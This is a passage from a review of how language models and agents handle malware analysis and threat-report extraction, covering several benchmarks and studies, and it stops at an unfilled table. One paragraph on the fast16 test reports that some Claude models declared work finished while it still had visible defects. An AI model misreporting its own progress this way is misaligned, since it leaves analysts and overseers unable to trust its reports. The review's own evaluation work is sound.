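Microsoft also reports that the agent built a strong enough case against one piece of malware from an advanced attacker to justify blocking it automatically, and that Microsoft's antivirus product, Defender, now blocks it. The project's web page, *Project Ire*, repeats the driver results but has no newer figures and omits the test on hard files. Microsoft plans to use the system inside its Defender organization under the name Binary Analyzer.

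### Right verdicts with wrong explanations

Both of Microsoft's tests measured verdicts, but analysts also need a correct explanation to decide what to do after blocking the file. For example, people have to change their passwords if the program steals them, and someone has to restore the files from backups if it encrypts them. A wrong explanation can lead analysts to do the wrong job first, even when the verdict is correct. An analyst who believed the agent's debugging claim about the program that disables antivirus software might have spent time trying to get around a defense that did not exist. Analysts also can't tell which sentences in a well-written report are wrong, so they have to check them all against the code, which takes much of the time the agent was meant to save.

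*Is "Knowing It's Malicious" Enough?* (Zheng, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations directly. Its benchmark, MalEval, contains 230 malicious Android apps, paired with 62 reports by experts at security companies, and 25 harmless apps that stand in for false alarms. Many of the reports cover a whole malware family, so several apps can share one.

MalEval tests models that have no analysis tools. Software first identifies which functions in the app can run. The model then summarizes each one, taking into account the functions that call it and those it calls, and rates how security-sensitive it is. The same model then receives the summaries of up to 300 of the highest-rated functions and writes a structured report. Zheng and colleagues score four tasks: finding the important functions, extracting evidence from them, combining the evidence into behaviors, and judging the whole app.

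To make the reports comparable, each piece of evidence must consist of an action, an asset and a target. If an app sends the phone's call log to the attacker's control server, for example, the entry is "send, call logs, C2 server". Zheng and colleagues used GPT-5 to convert the expert reports into the same format, and four researchers corrected the results. A model's entry earns 0.6 points if its action matches the expert's, 0.3 if the asset matches and 0.1 if the target matches. It needs 0.8 to count as a match, so the action and asset must be right, but the target can be wrong.

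The seven models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results are a historical baseline:

| Model | Evidence F1 | Behavior F1 | Malware confirmed | False alarms dismissed | Malware category F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 36% | 78% | 41% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 12% | 50% | 92% | 59% | 15% |
| Qwen3 32B | 20% | 55% | 98% | 46% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27% | 61% | 96% | 60% | 25% |
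| GPT-4o-mini | 19% | 55% | 97% | 36% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24% | 67% | 98% | 48% | 29% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30% | 60% | 90% | 88% | 33% |

Most of the models confirmed nearly all the malware but recovered little of the evidence that the experts considered important. Gemini confirmed 98% of the malicious apps, but its evidence F1 was only 24%. A panel of three other language models gave it 92% for how well the code it cited supported its claims, so it was mostly citing real code that did not match the main points in the experts' reports.

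The models also relied on surface cues. When Zheng and colleagues added details such as the app's name, version and signing information, Gemini dismissed 83% of the false alarms, up from 48%. There were so few harmless apps that one app changes these percentages by about four points. Across the models, however, the evidence scores changed little or inconsistently, so the extra details did not reliably help the models understand the code. Surface cues also misled a model into judging one app harmless because it used ordinary components for advertising and displaying web pages. The app showed a fake Instagram login page and sent the stolen passwords to a server.

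Another common problem was failing to join scattered facts into an attack chain. In one app, a model found code that stole login details and code that monitored notifications, but did not connect the two. The app used both for financial fraud. A fake exchange login page captured the password, and the notifications gave the attacker the one-time code for the second security check.

Zheng and colleagues read 350 of the models' reports and sorted the errors by cause. About 34% of the errors came from missing the decisive evidence and 24% from failing to connect the evidence. In another 36%, the model identified the behaviors correctly but chose the wrong category of malware. Rootkits, which the benchmark associates mainly with gaining higher privileges on the phone, were the hardest to categorize. Even the three strongest models misclassified at least 97% of them, usually as trojans.

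Information about how functions connect helps. When Zheng and colleagues removed information about callers and called functions, Claude's evidence F1 fell from 30% to 22%. Agents can follow these connections themselves, which is a reason to expect better results from them.

### Matching code to known techniques

MalEval's evidence scores may be somewhat too low. An app might not do everything described in the report on its family, and a model loses points if it finds something the experts left out. Work on a different kind of program suggests that such omissions are common. Xuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Adversary Tactics and Techniques in Malware Binaries with an LLM Agent*, built TTPDetect, an agent that matches functions in compiled malware to entries in ATT&CK. This is the US nonprofit MITRE's public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques, which security teams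 use as a shared vocabulary.

The first difficulty is the number of possible matches. ATT&CK has more than 200 techniques, so a program with 1,000 functions has over 200,000 pairs of function and technique to consider. TTPDetect reduces this number in steps:

1. The model gives each function a descriptive name and a short summary, starting with functions that don't call any others.
2. A search compares each technique's definition with the code and picks out the most similar functions.
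3. The model lists every technique that each function might plausibly show, and the system drops the pairs that don't appear on both lists.
4. For each remaining pair, the agent reads the function's callers and the functions it calls, as needed, and applies a checklist prepared in advance for that technique.

The surrounding code matters because the same action can have different purposes. One function in the test set collects browser cookies and saves them to a file. Under ATT&CK, this is "data staged" if the attacker is preparing to send the data elsewhere, but the function alone doesn't show this. Given only this function, the model wrongly classified it as not "data staged".

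The checklists help the agent distinguish techniques that sound alike. Security products often monitor programs through hooks, which are small pieces of code placed in Windows functions. Xuan and colleagues asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to list the techniques used by a malicious function that removes these hooks. The model correctly named "impair defenses" but added four wrong techniques, including "indicator removal", which means deleting traces of an attack. It had matched the idea of removal without checking what the function removed. With the checklist, the agent rejected "indicator removal".

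Xuan and colleagues tested TTPDetect on individual functions from 18 malware projects whose source code had leaked. They labeled functions in the source code, then compiled the programs and removed the names. TTPDetect averaged 93% precision and 94% recall over 2,534 yes-or-no decisions, well above the results of the simpler prompts they tried.

Whole programs without source code are a harder test. On eight of these, the agent's precision was 87%. Xuan and colleagues also report that the agent found 85.7% of the techniques in expert reports, but this means six out of seven techniques, because only two of the programs had suitable reports. The agent also found an average of 10.5 techniques per program that the reports did not mention, which the researchers checked by hand and judged correct. Two programs are too few to say how incomplete expert reports usually are, but they show that an extra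 finding isn't necessarily false.

### Where agents get stuck

A score for the finished answer doesn't show where an agent went wrong, so *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) looked at each stage separately. It tested nine Claude and GPT-5 models on 88 capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the agent reverse engineers a program to find a hidden string. The puzzles aren't malware, but they require many of the same skills and have a definite answer.

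Solve rates ranged from 45% for the coding model Codex to 62% for Claude Opus 4.7. On the harder of the two puzzle collections, failed runs completed the early stages about as often as successful ones. They first differed in recognizing the program's main algorithm, which 76% of successful runs did but only 46% of failed ones. At the next major step, working out exactly what input the program would accept, the figures were 49% and 19%. Successful runs moved on from reading the code to writing a script that could solve the puzzle, while failed runs tended to repeat commands and reanalyze the same program.

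Giving the agents a bigger budget or telling them to keep going rarely helped. When Benkraouda and colleagues raised the budget from $3 to $5 per puzzle, Opus 4.7 solved 14% of the puzzles it had failed before. Codex usually failed by giving up, and when it was told to keep going, 10–15% of those runs succeeded. They conclude that the main limit was the models' competence. They also report that newer models weren't always better, since GPT-5 solved 55% of the puzzles and GPT-5.4 solved 49%. However, each model had only one attempt at each puzzle, so this difference could easily be chance.

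Some of the successes may also have come from memory. Without seeing any program files, Opus 4.7 gave the exact answer to 7% of the puzzles in the easier collection, presumably because solutions are available online. No model could do this for any puzzle in the harder collection.

An agent can check its answer to a puzzle, but Microsoft points out that malware classification has no such automatic check and that expert review is the only definitive test. An agent that misunderstands a piece of malware can therefore finish its report without any sign of the error.

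### Explaining a log of what the program did

Another way to analyze malware is to run it in a sandbox and study the logs. *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can interpret these logs. Its malware section has 609 multiple-choice questions about Windows malware, including ransomware, password stealers and remote-access programs. Llama 3.2 90B drafted the questions, and security experts checked each one and edited it where necessary. Each question has up to ten options, and the model has to select all the correct ones and no others.

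The models answered 23–34% of the questions correctly, compared with at most about 4% for random guessing. Cyber Security News and other early coverage reported 15–28%, before Deason and colleagues fixed a bug in the benchmark's code that a Microsoft team had found. An answer counts as correct only if the model judges every option correctly. If a question has nine options and errors on them are independent, a model that judges each option correctly 88% of the time will get the whole question right only about a third of the time. The models may therefore have understood more than a third of what they read, although even one wrong item can mislead an analyst.

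Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, lacked the large advantage they have in mathematics and programming. Shortening the logs also made no significant difference, and Deason and colleagues take this as a sign that the models use only part of the data. The shortened logs still included the sandbox's own verdict and its list of ATT&CK techniques, so the models may have relied on the sandbox's conclusions.

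These results come from models released before GPT-5 and Claude 4, and they are no guide to current models. Some later researchers have left out the malware questions. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) reports only on the benchmark's other part, because the malware prompts are roughly 32,000 to 128,000 tokens long and its models were trained on sequences of at most 8,000. CrowdStrike, the security company that created the benchmark with Meta, argues in *Benchmaxxing* (2026) that organizations should rely mainly on private tests with their own data.

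### A complete investigation

The best evidence on recent models comes from a mid-2026 test by SentinelLABS, SentinelOne's research team, described in Red Sky Alliance's *Beyond Vulnerability Discovery*. The team tested models on fast16, a Windows sabotage program from 2005 that interferes with engineering software used to model nuclear weapons. The program contains 101 rules for finding and changing code inside other programs.

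One part of fast16 looks like a rootkit, here meaning malware that hides by interfering with the file system, and most human analysts mistook it for one at first. Five models from early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, reached the same conclusion when working alone and got no further. They would have been right to call the program malicious, but an analyst following their explanation would have looked for hidden files when the real danger was corrupted simulation results. The models were more useful as assistants. With help from Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, a less experienced analyst could do in 8–10 hours what had taken an expert three weeks.

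SentinelLABS then turned the investigation into an eight-stage test. The agent must first annotate the whole program and explain what it does, tying every claim to a specific place in the code. Later stages introduce software that fast16 might have targeted, other researchers' public reports, and new evidence that may contradict the agent's conclusions. The agents had no network access.

GPT-5.5 sometimes worked for a day or two without a break but never got past the first stage. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 got further but tended to report work as finished while it still had visible defects. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all eight stages in each of its three runs. SentinelOne's later summary, *AI vs AI* (2026), reports that two of six model families completed the test.

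GPT-5.6 Sol also made serious mistakes. In one run, it noticed that some of fast16's rules matched code in two unrelated engineering programs, and it suggested that fast16 might be a general compatibility tool. It then checked the changes those matches would produce and found a meaningful series in LS-DYNA, the program that fast16 targets, but only disconnected fragments in the other two. The model marked its theory as rejected so that later stages would not build on it.

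This is a clear advance on the agents that Benkraouda and colleagues studied, so the limit they found in early 2026 models does not apply to every later model. Their newest models, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7, both failed to complete the fast16 investigation alone. But fast16 is only one program, and each model had few runs. SentinelLABS had also already published its own analysis, some of which could have been in the newest models' training data. Expert operators set the goals, decided when to release new evidence and pointed out important mistakes.

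Simpler investigations may not need the newest model. AgID (2026), Italy's government agency for digital services, describes an agent using GPT-5.4 that reconstructed a complete multi-stage malware attack by itself and identified the type of malware. AgID is concerned that long investigations use a lot of paid tokens and that sensitive samples have to go to an outside company's servers. SentinelLABS's experiments used more than 23 billion tokens in total. The team also tried a cheaper model, GLM-5.2, in a single run with a $100 budget, and it made a decent attempt at the first stage.

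## How reliably do models extract facts from threat reports?

Language models find most of the important facts in a threat report, but they also return many that belong to other attacks. Reports contain a lot of history, comparison and advice, and a model that reads a whole report often mistakes a vulnerability or group that is merely mentioned for part of the attack. Models rarely invent facts outright. Reported results depend heavily on the scoring method, and published precision figures for broadly similar tasks range from 6% to 97%.

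### From sentences to whole reports

Mezzi and colleagues point out that earlier papers reporting precision of 83–97% used short inputs. Two papers by Wang and colleagues used single sentences of about 20 words. Hu and colleagues used paragraphs averaging 106 words and reported 88% precision for names and other entities and 97% for attack techniques. Real documents are much longer; the US government's emergency directive on the SolarWinds compromise, for example, has 1,764 words.

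A short passage is easier partly because someone has already chosen the part that describes the attack. Mezzi and colleagues give one example, in which a model extracted everything correctly from one paragraph but returned several groups and start dates for the full report, when the correct answer was one of each. Their main experiments used only full reports, and the earlier papers used different texts, labels and questions, so the comparison can't show how much of the drop in precision comes from length.

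The main experiments tested three models from 2024, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2, on 350 reports. Even the longest report, at 21,569 words, fitted into one prompt. The prompt instructed the model to act as a threat analyst, described step by step which facts to find, and required one record in a fixed format. The model had to choose the attack vector, meaning the attackers' way in, from a fixed list. Mezzi and colleagues took the few-shot examples and the fine-tuning data from 70% of the reports and tested on the other 30%, about 105 reports.

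The reference answers come from *Software Updates Strategies* (Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci, 2022), a study of how quickly companies need to install updates. Two researchers read the reports independently and disagreed on 42 of 652 entries, which a third researcher settled. Of these disagreements, 27 concerned the attack vector, where the reader has to fit a description into one of MITRE's categories. The two never disagreed about CVEs, because they could copy the identifiers from the text.

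Di Tizio and colleagues also warned that automatic tools would do worse than people at extracting CVEs, because a tool collects every CVE in a report, including those from past campaigns and related examples. They had found such errors in an older dataset, where software had linked CVEs to the group admin@338 because they appeared in a report about the Poison Ivy malware. That report describes several campaigns by different groups.

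### Results by type of fact

Each cell gives the F1 scores of GPT-4o, Gemini and Mistral, in that order:

| Fact | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat group | 87% / 89% / 89% | 84% / 82% / 82% | 68% / 80% / 68% |
| Campaign | 72% / 77% / 74% | 72% / 73% / 69% | 58% / 61% / 58% |
| CVEs exploited | 76% / 78% / 80% | 82% / 81% / 85% | 70% / 71% / 70% |
| Attack vector | 62% / 71% / 74% | 56% / 74% / 75% | 67% / 87% / 67% |

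The models were best at naming the threat group, though they got it wrong in 11–13% of cases when given no examples. A campaign counts as correct only if the model gives both the right group and the right start date, and requiring the date raised the error rate by another 12 to 15 points. Dates are hard because a report usually contains several. Di Tizio and colleagues quote a report on the group APT12 that mentions June 2014, a period from March 2011 to May 2014, and a phishing email sent on 24 August 2014. The correct answer is August 2014, because the email began the campaign.

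The zero-shot models found 87–90% of the CVEs that the attackers exploited (recall), but only 67–72% of the CVEs the models listed were correct (precision).

Mezzi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning and adding worked examples to the prompt do not significantly help. That is fair overall, but the effect of examples varied by task. They raised the F1 for CVEs by 3 to 6 points in all three models, while the scores for naming the group fell by 3 to 7 points. A seven-point change in naming the group is about seven of the 105 test reports, so the smaller changes may be noise.

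Fine-tuning lowered every model's scores for groups and campaigns. On CVEs, it raised Gemini's precision from 69% to 81% but lowered its recall from 90% to 63%. It clearly helped only Gemini on attack vectors, where F1 rose from 71% to 87%. This may be because the attack-vector task depends most on the annotators' conventions. A model can copy a CVE number from the page, but it has to learn from examples how the annotators sorted descriptions into categories.

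After fine-tuning, GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2 have identical precision, recall and F1 for all four types of fact, even though they come from different companies. Their results are also identical throughout a second experiment, in which the models described threat groups without a report. A mistake in handling the results seems more likely than coincidence. If so, only the results for Gemini and one of the other two models are real evidence about fine-tuning.

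The campaigns took place between 2008 and 2020, so the models may have been trained on the reports and answered partly from memory. But in the second experiment, the untuned models were given only a group's name and description, and they recalled at most 17% of the CVEs it had exploited. Most of their success with CVEs must therefore have come from reading the reports.

### A vulnerability that the attackers did not use

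A report by Cisco Talos, the threat research team of the network equipment maker Cisco, shows how easily a careful account can mislead a model. It describes Salt Typhoon, a group that broke into several large US telecommunications companies. The summary lists four CVEs, all in Cisco software:

- CVE-2018-0171
- CVE-2023-20198
- CVE-2023-20273
- CVE-2024-20399

Talos found evidence that Salt Typhoon had probably exploited the first vulnerability in one case. Other reports had said that the group was using the other three, but Talos found nothing to confirm this. In all the other incidents it investigated, the attackers got into Cisco devices with stolen login details.

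A reasonable record of Talos's findings would name Salt Typhoon as the group, CVE-2018-0171 as the exploited vulnerability and "valid accounts" as the main attack vector. A model that listed all four CVEs would have 100% recall but 25% precision, for an F1 of 40%. All four identifiers are real and appear in the report, so checking them against the text or the National Vulnerability Database would not reveal the error. To avoid it, the model has to connect the report's list of CVEs with the sentences above the list.

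Two later passages could also cause extraction errors. The report mentions CVE-2018-0171 again, this time for attacks by an unidentified party that appear to be unrelated to Salt Typhoon. It ends with two IP addresses under the heading "Indicators of Compromise", with a note that they belong to the unrelated attacks. A program that collected everything under that heading would wrongly attribute both addresses to Salt Typhoon.

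The harm from the extra CVEs depends on how the extracted data is used. Talos recommends fixing all four vulnerabilities, so a company that patched them all would lose little. But a researcher counting the vulnerabilities Salt Typhoon exploits would get the wrong answer, and so would an investigator trying to identify the group by its use of CVE-2024-20399. The correct record is also somewhat debatable, since a strict annotator might leave out a vulnerability that the group only "likely" exploited.

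### Newer models on the same reports

Qian (2026), in *From Unreliable to Usable*, returned to Di Tizio and colleagues' reports with models from 2026. Two were low-cost, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, and the third, GPT-6.1-Sol, was a flagship model included as a check. They had to extract threat groups, CVEs and attack techniques for getting in. On the 93 test reports, the low-cost models found nearly everything in the reference but buried it in other answers:

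| Fact | DeepSeek precision | DeepSeek recall | GLM precision | GLM recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat group | 34% | 96% | 28% | 98% |
| CVE | 6% | 86% | 7% | 88% |
| Attack technique | 30% | 81% | 17% | 81% |

The flagship model did no better, with 6% precision and 90% recall on CVEs and almost the same score as DeepSeek on threat groups.

Qian then ran a text search for the wrong CVEs and found that 99.7–99.8% of them appeared in the report, so the models had made up very few. To find out why answers were wrong, Qian had annotators label a sample of 360 answers, covering all three types. They checked whether each answer was in the text, whether it belonged to the attack that the report was about, and whether its role in the attack was right. Qian then weighted the sample to represent the full set of answers.

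Qian reports that 65.6% of the false positives were background mentions, meaning real names, CVEs or techniques that the report discussed but not as part of the attack. Another 19.9% were part of the attack but missing from the reference, and only 1.2% had no support in the text. These percentages seem to use the wrong denominator, because they add up to 100% only if the correct answers, about 13%, are included. As shares of the false positives alone, they would be roughly 75%, 23% and 1.4%, which slightly strengthens Qian's conclusion that background mentions are the main problem.

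The annotators were two language models, Kimi K3 and MiniMax M3, and a third model settled the harder disagreements. Their agreement was fairly good when borderline cases were excluded, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.79 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), but it fell to 0.68 when those cases were included. Agreement between models is also weaker evidence than agreement between experts, because the annotators may share the tendency under study to accept a mere mention as part of the attack. The finding that the models being tested rarely invent CVEs is firmer, since it rests on a text search. The split of the remaining errors between background mentions and gaps in the reference is less certain until people have checked a sample, which Qian plans to do.

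Background mentions were again the largest group of errors, at 51%, on 30 newer reports from 2022 to 2025. The reference answers for these reports came from language models too, and the annotators agreed less often.

### Why precision is 70% in one study and 6% in the other

The 2024 and 2026 studies used the same collection of reports but counted CVEs differently, so the tenfold gap between their results does not show that models became worse at finding CVEs. Mezzi and colleagues asked for the vulnerabilities the attacking group had exploited, as part of one record for the whole report, and got a precision of about 70%. Qian counted every CVE the models returned, but the reference lists only the main ones for each campaign.

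That choice limits how high precision can be. GLM returned an average of 15.1 CVEs per report and the reference never had more than two, so even if GLM had found both every time, its precision could not have exceeded 2 ÷ 15.1, or 13%. Di Tizio and colleagues found no exploited vulnerability in 190 of about 350 campaigns, so for many reports the right answer is no CVE.

The same ceiling makes it hard to tell whether a flagship model is any better. A more capable model that also returned every CVE in the text would score just as badly, even if it could identify the ones the attackers had used. Qian's result shows that switching to a better model does not fix the problem under this setup. It is weaker evidence about how well such a model could pick out the relevant CVEs if the prompt explicitly asked for only those.

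Qian tried stricter prompts with the low-cost models. Asking for only the main entities raised the average F1 for threat groups from 68% to 79% with DeepSeek and from 64% to 80% with GLM, but added only about one point for CVEs. Limiting DeepSeek to three answers raised its precision on CVEs from 6% to 38%, but its average F1 barely changed. The limit probably mostly shortened the very long lists for a few reports, which weigh heavily when all the answers are pooled, and did little to help the model choose the right CVEs.

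*CortexCTI* (2026) tested models on about 60 passages of up to 900 characters each. It counted every mention of a group, tool, vulnerability or similar item as correct, even if the mention was only background. GPT-5.4 had a precision of 85% and a recall of 87%. Most false positives from the smaller GPT-5.4-mini were labelling errors: 38% had the wrong type, such as a tool labelled as malware, and 29% included too much or too little of the text. These figures don't measure the same thing as Qian's, because a model could do very well on this test and still attribute all four CVEs to Salt Typhoon.

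Group names cause a similar difficulty, because security companies give the same group different names. If the reference has APT41 and the model answers "Winnti Group", a simple comparison marks a correct answer wrong. In an appendix, Qian reports that accepting aliases raised DeepSeek's precision on groups from 39% to 57%. The main result is 34%, so those figures must come from a different set of reports or way of counting, but they show how much the matching rule matters. Hakim and Song (2026), in *Ranked by the Matcher*, found that the F1 for one fixed set of extracted facts ranged from 16% to 70% depending on that rule.

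Which figure is more useful depends on the security team's purpose. A team that wants to index every CVE in its library of reports needs high recall and can ignore Qian's low precision, although a simple text search would build the same index at almost no cost. If the team instead wants to know what attackers exploited, the model has to judge relevance, and Mezzi and colleagues' 67–72% is closer to what a 2024 model would have achieved.

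### What a model's confidence is worth

A model that makes many mistakes could still be useful if its confidence scores showed which answers were doubtful, because people could check those and accept the rest. The scores would need to match the model's accuracy, so that, for example, about 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are right.

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) helped to make standard. It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

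$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m-\text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the total number of answers and $n_m$ the number in bin $m$. The Brier score uses no bins. It compares the confidence $p_i$ of each answer with the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and averages the squared differences:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

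A perfect ECE or Brier score is zero. Suppose a model extracts ten CVEs, five with 90% confidence and five with 60%, and three in each group are right. The 90% bin has a gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and the 60% bin has no gap, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15. For the Brier score, each right answer at 90% adds 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.81, while each right answer at 60% adds 0.16 and each wrong one adds 0.36. The total is 2.85, and dividing by ten gives a Brier score of 0.285.

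Now suppose the model gives all ten answers 60% confidence. Six are right, so its ECE is zero, but its confidence is useless for choosing which answers to check. The Brier score is 0.24, only a little better than before, because the confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. *Calibration of Neural Networks* (2023) notes another weakness of ECE, that its value depends on the number of bins.

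Mezzi and colleagues could measure calibration only for GPT-4o, because the other two models did not reveal the probabilities they assigned to each token. They multiplied the probabilities of the tokens in each part of the record to get a confidence for that part. Each cell below gives the ECE and then the Brier score:

| Fact | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat group | 0.16 / 0.15 | 0.17 / 0.15 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
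| Campaign | 0.25 / 0.26 | 0.26 / 0.28 | 0.48 / 0.48 |
| CVE | 0.28 / 0.32 | 0.35 / 0.37 | 0.18 / 0.21 |
| Attack vector | 0.13 / 0.46 | 0.19 / 0.49 | 0.27 / 0.58 |

In the first three rows, the ECE and Brier score are close to each other and, for the untuned model, close to the error rate. If a model gives every answer 100% confidence, both measures equal its error rate. We would therefore expect results like these if GPT-4o were almost certain of every answer, which fits Mezzi and colleagues' description of the model as overconfident. An analyst could hardly use such confidence scores to decide which CVEs to check first.

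Few-shot examples made calibration slightly worse, and fine-tuning made it clearly worse for everything except CVEs. The Brier score reported for attack vectors seems too high for an ECE of 0.13. The Brier score is roughly the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy plus a term that cannot exceed 0.25, so at that ECE it should be no more than about 0.4. Mezzi and colleagues may have calculated the two measures on different sets of answers.

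Qian used a simpler method, asking the newer models to state their confidence from 0 to 100. More than 97% of the stated values were 80 or higher. The averages were in the 80s or 90s, but only 5–32% of the answers were correct, and the expected calibration error (ECE) on the test reports was between 0.59 and 0.88. The flagship model was also overconfident, with an ECE of 0.63 to 0.94.

Part of this gap comes from the scoring. When a model gives 95% confidence that a report mentions a certain CVE, the report usually does mention it, but Qian's scoring marks the answer wrong if the CVE is not in the reference. But the stated confidence was still far too high when Qian used the annotators' labels, which credit relevant answers that the reference leaves out.

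### Asking the same question again

Inconsistent answers to the same question are another possible warning sign. Mezzi and colleagues ran each few-shot and fine-tuned model ten times on the same input, with settings meant to minimize randomness, and estimated an interval for each average score. They report that the widest interval for extraction was 0.02, or two percentage points, but their table lists one of 0.03 for the fine-tuned GPT-4o's recall on CVEs. None of the few-shot intervals for extraction was wider than 0.01.

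A variation of one or two points between runs suggests consistency more than inconsistency, and it is a minor problem when a model gets 30% of its CVEs wrong. Mezzi and colleagues, however, treat it as evidence that the models are inconsistent and add it to their case against using them.

However, the test's intervals describe an average over all the reports, so they don't show how often a second run on the same report gives a different record, which an analyst would want to know. On a second run, a model could correct one answer and get another wrong without changing its score. The intervals may also be too narrow, since GPT-4o's few-shot score for campaigns was 72% in the main experiment, outside its interval of 69–70% from the repeated runs.

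Some variation between runs is harmless. SentinelOne's *From Narrative to Knowledge Graph* describes tests in which five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, had to extract malicious addresses and files and label their roles. Some reports list an IP address in a table without explaining its use. If most of the report is about the attackers' control servers, one analyst may label the address a control server and another may write "none" for lack of evidence. Both choices are defensible, and the models switched between such labels from run to run. SentinelOne therefore accepted more than one answer in ambiguous cases.

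Variation between samples can also help identify correct answers. Qian increased the randomness, took five samples for each piece of text and counted how many of them contained each answer. An answer that appeared in all five was more likely to be correct than one that appeared in two. Ranking CVEs in this way and keeping the top 30% raised precision from 5–6% to 17–19%. In a simulation, someone who reviewed only the top 20% would have found 96% of the correct CVEs, although most of the answers at the top of the list would still be wrong.

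Ranking threat group names by how often they appear in the report worked better than measuring agreement between samples, and it takes much less computation. It raised precision in the top 30% by 34 to 37 points, compared with 18 to 23 for agreement, probably because a report usually repeats the name of the group it is about. Counting did not work for attack techniques, which reports tend to describe without using MITRE's names.

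A model can make the same mistake every time, so agreement between its samples cannot show that an answer is true. If it misreads the four CVEs listed in the Salt Typhoon report as exploited vulnerabilities, it may well return all four in all five samples. For threat groups, Qian found that 11 of the 13 answers with the highest agreement were wrong. People who checked only the answers with low agreement would miss these errors.

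Qian also tested this by adding one false sentence to each of 45 reports. When the sentence stated that the attackers had used a certain CVE, DeepSeek included that CVE in 96% of cases and GLM in all of them. This is not a very fair test, since the models were meant to record what the report stated and could not check whether the sentence was true. In a more telling version, the added sentence mentioned a fake CVE and stated plainly that it was unrelated to the case. DeepSeek still attributed it to the attack in 12 of the 45 reports, with high stated confidence and high agreement between samples. GLM did so in fewer than 5% of cases. Qian did not run these tests on the flagship model.

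### Checking candidates one at a time

Models find most of the right answers and fail mainly by adding wrong ones, so a natural remedy is to collect every candidate first and then decide whether each one belongs. *Uncovering Reliable Indicators* (Froudakis, Avgetidis and colleagues, 2025) does this for indicators of compromise, the addresses, domains and file fingerprints that can reveal an attack. An ordinary pattern-matching program collects the candidates. In a preliminary test on ten reports with 517 real indicators, the program missed only nine but produced 126 false positives, including harmless sites such as github.com.

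Their system, LANCE, then gives GPT-4o the text around each candidate and asks whether the candidate is malicious and why. It splits long reports into overlapping segments and combines the answers from each by vote. On 50 reports with nearly 1,800 candidates, LANCE had an F1 of 97.6%. Because 79% of the candidates were malicious, labeling every candidate malicious would have given an F1 of about 88%.

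This is the same GPT-4o that did poorly with full reports in Mezzi and colleagues' tests, so how the model is prompted seems to matter. But the task was also easier, because many reports end with a list of malicious indicators. The reference answers were not fully independent of LANCE either. For half of the reports, the human annotators could see LANCE's labels while labelling. A senior analyst reviewed only the reports in which LANCE and the two junior analysts disagreed about at least one indicator. When all three agreed on every indicator in a report, any mistakes they shared stayed in the reference answers.

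*ARBITRA* (Jin and Shin, 2026) applies the same idea to ATT&CK techniques. Several models with different roles read the full report and propose techniques. The system then uses evidence from the text to weigh the arguments for and against each proposal. ARBITRA was more precise than sentence-by-sentence systems and newer general models, including GPT-5.5. When Jin and Shin added conflicting statements or material from other reports, ARBITRA lost about half as much precision as the general models did.

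Having a model check extracted facts helps only if it can distinguish relevant facts from background mentions, and some models can't. Qian had the two low-cost models verify their own answers on threat groups. DeepSeek judged 93% of the correct groups to be part of the attack, but also 93% of the wrong ones that appeared in the text, so its check didn't separate them. GLM accepted 87% of the correct groups and 50% of the wrong ones. A team can measure how well a checker does this by testing it on a few reports with known answers.

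People can also check the model's output. Froudakis and colleagues found that analysts who saw LANCE's labels and reasons needed 43% less time than those who labelled the indicators themselves. SentinelOne reports a much larger saving, from 41 minutes per report for a human analyst to an average of 3.3 minutes for a model, but that figure excludes the time a person would need to review the output. The 43% estimate is therefore more realistic for a team that intends to verify what the model extracts.

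## How well do models perform the judgements of a threat analyst?

Language models are good at threat-analysis tasks that consist of matching a short description with an entry in a public catalogue. They do worse when the evidence is scattered, when several answers are defensible, or when the answer depends on an organization's own priorities. The best 2025 models picked the right attack technique for a short scenario about 76% of the time, but named the responsible threat group at most 39% of the time without web access. Small models with security training can match much larger ones on some catalogue tasks, but the benefit of that training mostly disappears on tasks it did not cover.

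### The standard tests

The usual starting point is a benchmark from 2024. Alam, Bhusal and colleagues (2024), in *CTIBench*, wanted to test comprehension and problem-solving, because earlier benchmarks mostly rewarded memorization. Their tasks include mapping a CVE to its type of weakness and naming a threat group. The successor, *AthenaBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2025), draws newer items from MITRE's and the NVD's databases, removes duplicates and adds a task on choosing defences. Four of its tasks call for an analyst's judgement:

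- **Attack technique.** An attacker with administrator access to a Windows server stops the security software, prevents its real-time scanning from restarting and excludes a folder from monitoring. The answer is T1562, the ATT&CK entry for "impair defenses".
- **Weakness type.** A WordPress plugin fails to verify that a request is genuine, so an attacker who tricks an administrator into clicking a link can lock that person out of the site. The answer is CWE-352, cross-site request forgery.
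- **Threat group.** The attackers control their malware through Google Sheets and Google Drive, host it on free web services and use malware called VOLDEMORT, DUSTTRAP and TOUGHPROGRESS. The answer is APT41.
- **Mitigations.** An attacker with administrator credentials schedules a hidden program to run at 3 a.m. The answer is a set of four entries from ATT&CK's list of defences, which cover user accounts, privileged accounts, operating-system settings and audits.

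The table gives accuracy, except for mitigations, where an item can have several right answers and the score is F1. A dash means the researchers did not run the test.

| Task | GPT-4o (2024) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | GPT-5 (2025) | GPT-5 with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
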